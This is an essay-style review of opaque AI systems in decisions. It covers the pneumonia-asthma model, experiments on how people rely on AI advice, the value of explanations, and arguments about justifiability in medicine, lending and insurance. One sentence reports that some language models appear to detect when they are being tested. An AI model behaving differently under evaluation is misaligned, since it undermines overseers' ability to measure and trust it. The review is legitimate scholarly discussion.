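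Comparing outcomes across groups, as Krishnan proposes, would reveal this problem if the hospital recorded the condition and thought to check it. But when many groups are checked, some will look bad by chance. If the hospital split its 1,000 cases into 50 groups of 20, and the system's true accuracy was 95 per cent in every group, there would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one group had four or more errors. A group with five errors could therefore be the result of bad luck, although twelve errors are far too many to explain that way.

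### Pneumonia and asthma

A system can pass a fair test and still be dangerous in use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a large American project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

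The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, they would have been at much higher risk.

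Nobody had seen this rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers assumed the networks had learned it from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing one number.

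Some invented figures show why testing could not reveal the problem. Suppose 5 per cent of patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 20 per cent would die if sent home. The hospitals put nearly all of them in intensive care, so the training and test data both show a death rate of about 5 per cent. A model that predicts 5 per cent is correct on both. If doctors then use the model to send these patients home, the death rate rises to 20 per cent. Testing the model on ten times as many patients from the same hospitals would only confirm the 5 per cent prediction more precisely.

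The tank network described earlier failed in snow because its surroundings changed. In the pneumonia case, the patients could be the same as before, but using the model changes their treatment. Lenders have a related problem, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its test data leave out the applicants it refused. A good score on past borrowers doesn't show how well a model would judge people the old rules excluded.

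Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the model would be good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the model predicts that correctly. Caruana also notes that such patterns raise a model's accuracy on the test set. A developer who judged models only by that score would have a reason to keep them.

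Two decades after the original study, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests at 0.846. The asthma pattern appeared again, in a curve anyone could inspect. The curves also showed two patterns that the original researchers had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care. If doctors agreed, they could delete or redraw those curves.

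This is a strong argument for looking inside a model, but the asthma pattern could also have been found with a black box. Anyone could have run the neural network twice for the same patient, with and without asthma, and compared the two risks. The pneumonia data had only 46 features, so testing them all this way would have been quick. Testing combinations is harder, because there are 1,035 even if only pairs are counted. A second dataset in the same paper, on patients who return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 features and nearly eight million pairs. Once a pattern is found, someone who knows how hospitals treat these patients still has to recognise that it is misleading.

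Computational reliabilism can accommodate much of this lesson. A doctor's objection to the asthma rule is expert knowledge, and experience in one hospital need not carry over to another. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that Watson for Oncology, an AI system that IBM developed to recommend cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen. But experts can object to a pattern only if they know about it. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, includes this problem in his account of two ways in which opacity matters in medicine. Opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model will work on new cases, and it can hinder doctors and machines from making good decisions together.

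Testing a language model may change the behaviour being measured, because some models show signs of detecting when they are being tested.

### When people ignore good advice

A system that remains accurate in use may still not improve decisions, because a person often decides how to act on its output. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Organisations commonly provide this oversight by having the system advise a person who makes the final decision.

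A short formula shows what the person's behaviour does to accuracy. Suppose the question has only two possible answers. A person alone is right in a share p of cases, and the system is right in a share a. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the person switches to the system's answer in a share s of the disagreements, regardless of which of them is right, the final accuracy is

p + s·(a − p).

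Someone who never switches to the system's answer keeps their own accuracy, p, and someone who always switches gets the system's accuracy, a. To do better than both, people have to switch more often when the system is right than when it is wrong.

Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, then saw the output of a system with 86 per cent accuracy and could change their answers. They received extra pay for correct answers. People without the system were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and people with it 53.9 per cent. Buijsman attributes this result to participants keeping their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with the system.

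That can't be the whole explanation. If people had switched in the other 28 per cent without regard to who was right, their accuracy by the formula would have been 55.5 + 0.28·(86 − 55.5), or about 64 per cent. Either they tended to switch when the system was wrong, or the people with the system started out worse, or the system was less accurate on these reviews than its overall score suggests. In any case, the system's much higher accuracy didn't carry over to the final decisions.

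Telling people how accurate a system is has only a modest effect on how often they agree with it. In a study by Yin and colleagues, also cited by Buijsman, participants who were told that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, while those told it was 60 per cent accurate agreed 75 per cent of the time. Seeing the model's results had a larger effect. Agreement settled at around 75 per cent when participants saw the model get 55 per cent right, and at 85 to 90 per cent when they saw it get everything right.

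### When people stop checking

People can also rely on a system too much. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a job that needed mathematical skill. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew who the strong candidates were. Some recruiters worked alone, while others had recommendations from an AI system that was right 75, 85 or 100 per cent of the time. Recruiters with the 85 per cent system made less accurate assessments than those with the 75 per cent system. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to select whoever the system recommended.

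Dell'Acqua explains this with a mathematical model. A recruiter sees a signal s, between 0 and 1, about whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can follow the signal or make an effort, at a cost C, and find out for certain. A correct decision is worth 1. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that this one is good is

s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)),

where a is now the precision of the machine. The recruiter makes the effort only if this chance lies between C and 1 − C, because otherwise the signal is convincing enough. With an effort cost of 0.1, the formulas give these results:

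| Precision a | Accuracy of machine alone | Candidates the recruiter doesn't check | Accuracy of recruiter with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 59% | 98.4% |

The better machine leads to slightly worse decisions because the recruiter checks fewer candidates. Checking fewer is still reasonable, since the recruiter's average payoff, net of effort, rises from 0.90 with the useless machine to 0.91 and then 0.94. An employer who values the recruiter's time might also prefer the better machine.

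The model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, which real recruiters were far from achieving. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out their approximate accuracy from Dell'Acqua's statistical results:

| Help from AI | Accuracy of recruiters |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate system | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate system | 74.4% |

On these figures, the difference between the two systems was only one percentage point. Collins points out that the recruiters also read different descriptions of the systems. One was said to have performed "very well" and the other "well", for example, so the stated accuracy may not have caused the difference. Collins doubts that the result on accuracy would hold up in a new experiment but is more confident about the result on time and effort.

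Collins concludes, contrary to the usual view, that the recruiters intervened too much. If they had accepted every recommendation from the 85 per cent system, they would have been right 85 per cent of the time. For simple predictions like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters.

This complicates the argument for explanations based on such experiments. The experiments show that a more accurate system doesn't automatically lead to better decisions, but if only outcomes matter, automating the decision is another possible remedy. Its success depends on how accurate the system remains in use, and nobody would be there to notice a misleading pattern like the one for asthma. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better final results than the alternatives, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. A hospital can test whether it does by comparing doctors' decisions with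 and without the system, and by scoring the system alone.

### Whether explanations improve reliance

Krishnan's third suggestion was that people could combine their judgement with a system's if they knew which features it had considered. There is little experimental support for this. In the studies Buijsman reviews, showing people the importance of each feature, or what would have changed the output, improved their performance little or not at all. The same people were usually no better at predicting the system's outputs for new cases. Buijsman infers that the explanations explained nothing, and that little can therefore be learned from the studies about the value of real understanding. His inference is reasonable, but it means that the benefit of better explanations is still mostly untested.

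Telling people how accurate a system is can be more useful than an explanation for deciding when to rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which people looked for deceptive hotel reviews. Some saw heat maps marking the words that influenced the output, and others were told the system's accuracy. Those told the accuracy were better at recognising when the system's judgement was better than their own. A likely reason is that the heat maps didn't show how often such outputs were correct.

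More recent results are mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. The gain was 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation and 3.8 when it gave separate advice for different kinds of input. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

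Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easier to check. Suppose a system classifies 8,633 as not prime. A heat map over the four digits would be useless. The explanation "8,633 = 89 × 97" lets anyone confirm the answer in a minute, though it doesn't show how the system found it. Buijsman cites two studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced overreliance and improved performance.

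Explanations may also keep people alert. In an experiment by Nicolas Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. People who got no explanations relied on the chatbot more, which worked well while it was accurate. When its accuracy fell, they kept relying on it just as much, and those who had relied on it most did worst.

Another approach is to keep the person's judgement separate from the system's, so that the system can't influence it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses data from several earlier experiments, including one on hotel reviews, and reports that aggregating independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. This fits the formula for disagreements. If people are bad at deciding when to switch to the system's answer, a fixed rule for combining the two answers may decide better, and it doesn't require an explanation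 from either the person or the system.

### Whether outcomes are all that matters

One argument for using an opaque system is that it leads to better decisions. Buijsman connects this argument with what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. The standard example is a criminal trial, which sometimes convicts an innocent person but is justified if it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent.

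The example also suggests what this view leaves out. A defendant has a right to hear the charge and answer it, and most people would want to keep that right even if a machine could reach the correct verdict slightly more often without a hearing. Buijsman discusses several philosophers who make a similar point about AI. Three of them would give an applicant who is refused a loan different reasons to demand an explanation:

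- Kate Vredenburgh appeals to a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules well enough to pursue their goals under them, and to have mistakes and unfairness put right afterwards. The applicant might want to know whether to pay off a debt before applying again, or whether the bank had the wrong income on file.
- Bram Vaassen appeals to autonomy. The applicant can't plan a life around decisions whose grounds are unknown.
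- Seth Lazar appeals to legitimacy. The bank's system gives it power over applicants, and in a democracy people may demand that those who hold power over them justify how they use it. This would be true even if every decision were for the common good.

These reasons call for different kinds of explanation. Correctly telling an applicant that £2,000 less debt would have changed the result largely meets Vaassen's concern and part of Vredenburgh's. It does little to meet Lazar's, because it doesn't show that the bank was entitled to judge people by that standard. To show that, the bank might publish what its system is for, how it measures success and how errors are distributed among groups. Buijsman thinks such information lets people challenge the system as a whole but not the reasoning behind a single refusal.

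Challenging decisions also improves outcomes, so someone who cares only about results has a reason to want it. An applicant may accept all the facts in the file and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion, but will find it hard to argue against reasoning they don't know. Developers also need to learn from mistakes. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the cause easy to guess, but many errors are subtler. Buijsman admits that hoping to repair such errors with explanations may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a network besides retraining it.

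Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies believing a system's result, but they say explicitly that this isn't enough to justify acting on it, though people often cite them as saying that reliability settles what to do. For example, a reliable system might detect a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor might give antibiotics at once for safety, while another might wait for symptoms, also for safety, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both doctors believe the output, so even a more accurate system wouldn't settle their disagreement.

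For similar reasons, they think a black box need not threaten patients' autonomy. A system that ranks treatments by how much they extend life could override the wishes of a patient who cares more about avoiding pain. They see the lack of choice as the problem, and think a doctor can discuss a range of treatments without explaining how the system ranked them. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The point about choice also helps the loan applicant less, because he or she has no options to discuss, only a refusal to respond to.

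### Whether human experts do any better

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that human experts can't fully explain their decisions either. London makes this point about doctors, and Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners even though they can't explain everything inside them.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, compares opaque systems to a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist can point to protein deposits in a certain region, describe years of training on such scans and cite an excellent record. Colleagues would normally accept this, even though nobody can be sure that nothing else influenced the diagnosis. Peters argues that an opaque system could in principle have similar support, and that demanding complete transparency would rule out trusting scientists too.

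The comparison justifies a lower standard of explanation, but not the lack of any standard. The neuroradiologist's record is only part of the reason to rely on their judgment, and a colleague can look at the same region of the scan and disagree. Buijsman makes much the same reply to London, arguing that people's reasons may be incomplete but others can evaluate them. Peters also denies that reliability is sufficient and, among other conditions, wants developers to provide explanations that are understandable, plausible and faithful enough for the purpose.

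Some philosophers now want to demand this kind of support instead of transparency. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) call it algorithmic justifiability, the ability to help people understand why a decision is correct. In *All you need is…. justification*, they argue that it serves fairness and contestability better than transparency. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a similar idea in *Justifiability and AI*. The factors of 8,633 are a perfect justification in this sense, because they prove the answer however the system found it.

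Predictions are harder to justify because nobody can prove today that a borrower will default next year. A justification has to cite evidence that people already recognise as relevant, such as large debts. An opaque model may be more accurate than a loan officer because it uses patterns that no one has recognised. In those cases, the bank would have to give up some of the extra accuracy or justify its decision only by the model's past accuracy.

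### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman proposes that people must be able to explain the final decision, but not necessarily the system that helped them make it. This rules out many arrangements in which a system recommends a decision and a person approves it, because the person often can't give independent reasons for it. The proposal still permits opaque systems in other roles.

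One system helps doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by suggesting possibilities to consider and the tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. The doctors, rather than the system, then make the diagnosis from the test results, which they know how to interpret and can explain to others.

In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the woman was referred for further examination. This saved work and found more cancers. Such a pair does well when the two make different mistakes. If each missed 20 per cent of cancers independently, together they would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, but if they missed the same ones, the second reader would find no additional cancers. The pair also raises every false alarm that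 either one raises, so the method needs a good follow-up examination.

The last example is a health insurer whose system pays claims automatically if they score high enough. An employee examines every other claim without help from the system and pays many of them. Every rejection is therefore a decision that an employee made and can explain. The automatic payments rest on the system's reliability alone, but nobody is likely to contest those.

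The sepsis system deals best with the problem of unrecognised patterns, because it can use them to choose a test that gives doctors evidence they can cite. An opaque system used this way can add to what people know without requiring them to accept its conclusions on trust.

Still, each arrangement leaves some of the system's choices unexplained. A doctor can explain a diagnosis from the tests that were done, but may not know why the system didn't suggest another test that would have changed it. A woman whom only the AI system flagged can learn the result of her follow-up, but perhaps not why she needed one. If the insurer's system sent one group's claims for examination more often than another's, the first group would wait longer for their money, even if the employees treated every claim fairly. The employees might also become suspicious of any claim that the system hadn't paid.

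The insurer could detect the unequal delays by comparing groups, as Krishnan recommends, without knowing how the system works. Explaining the delay to a particular customer would be harder, because no person decided to examine the claim. Whether the insurer owes the customer that explanation depends partly on how much harm the delay does. A three-week wait for approval of an operation could matter as much as a refusal, unlike a three-day wait for a refund on a pair of glasses, which is a nuisance.
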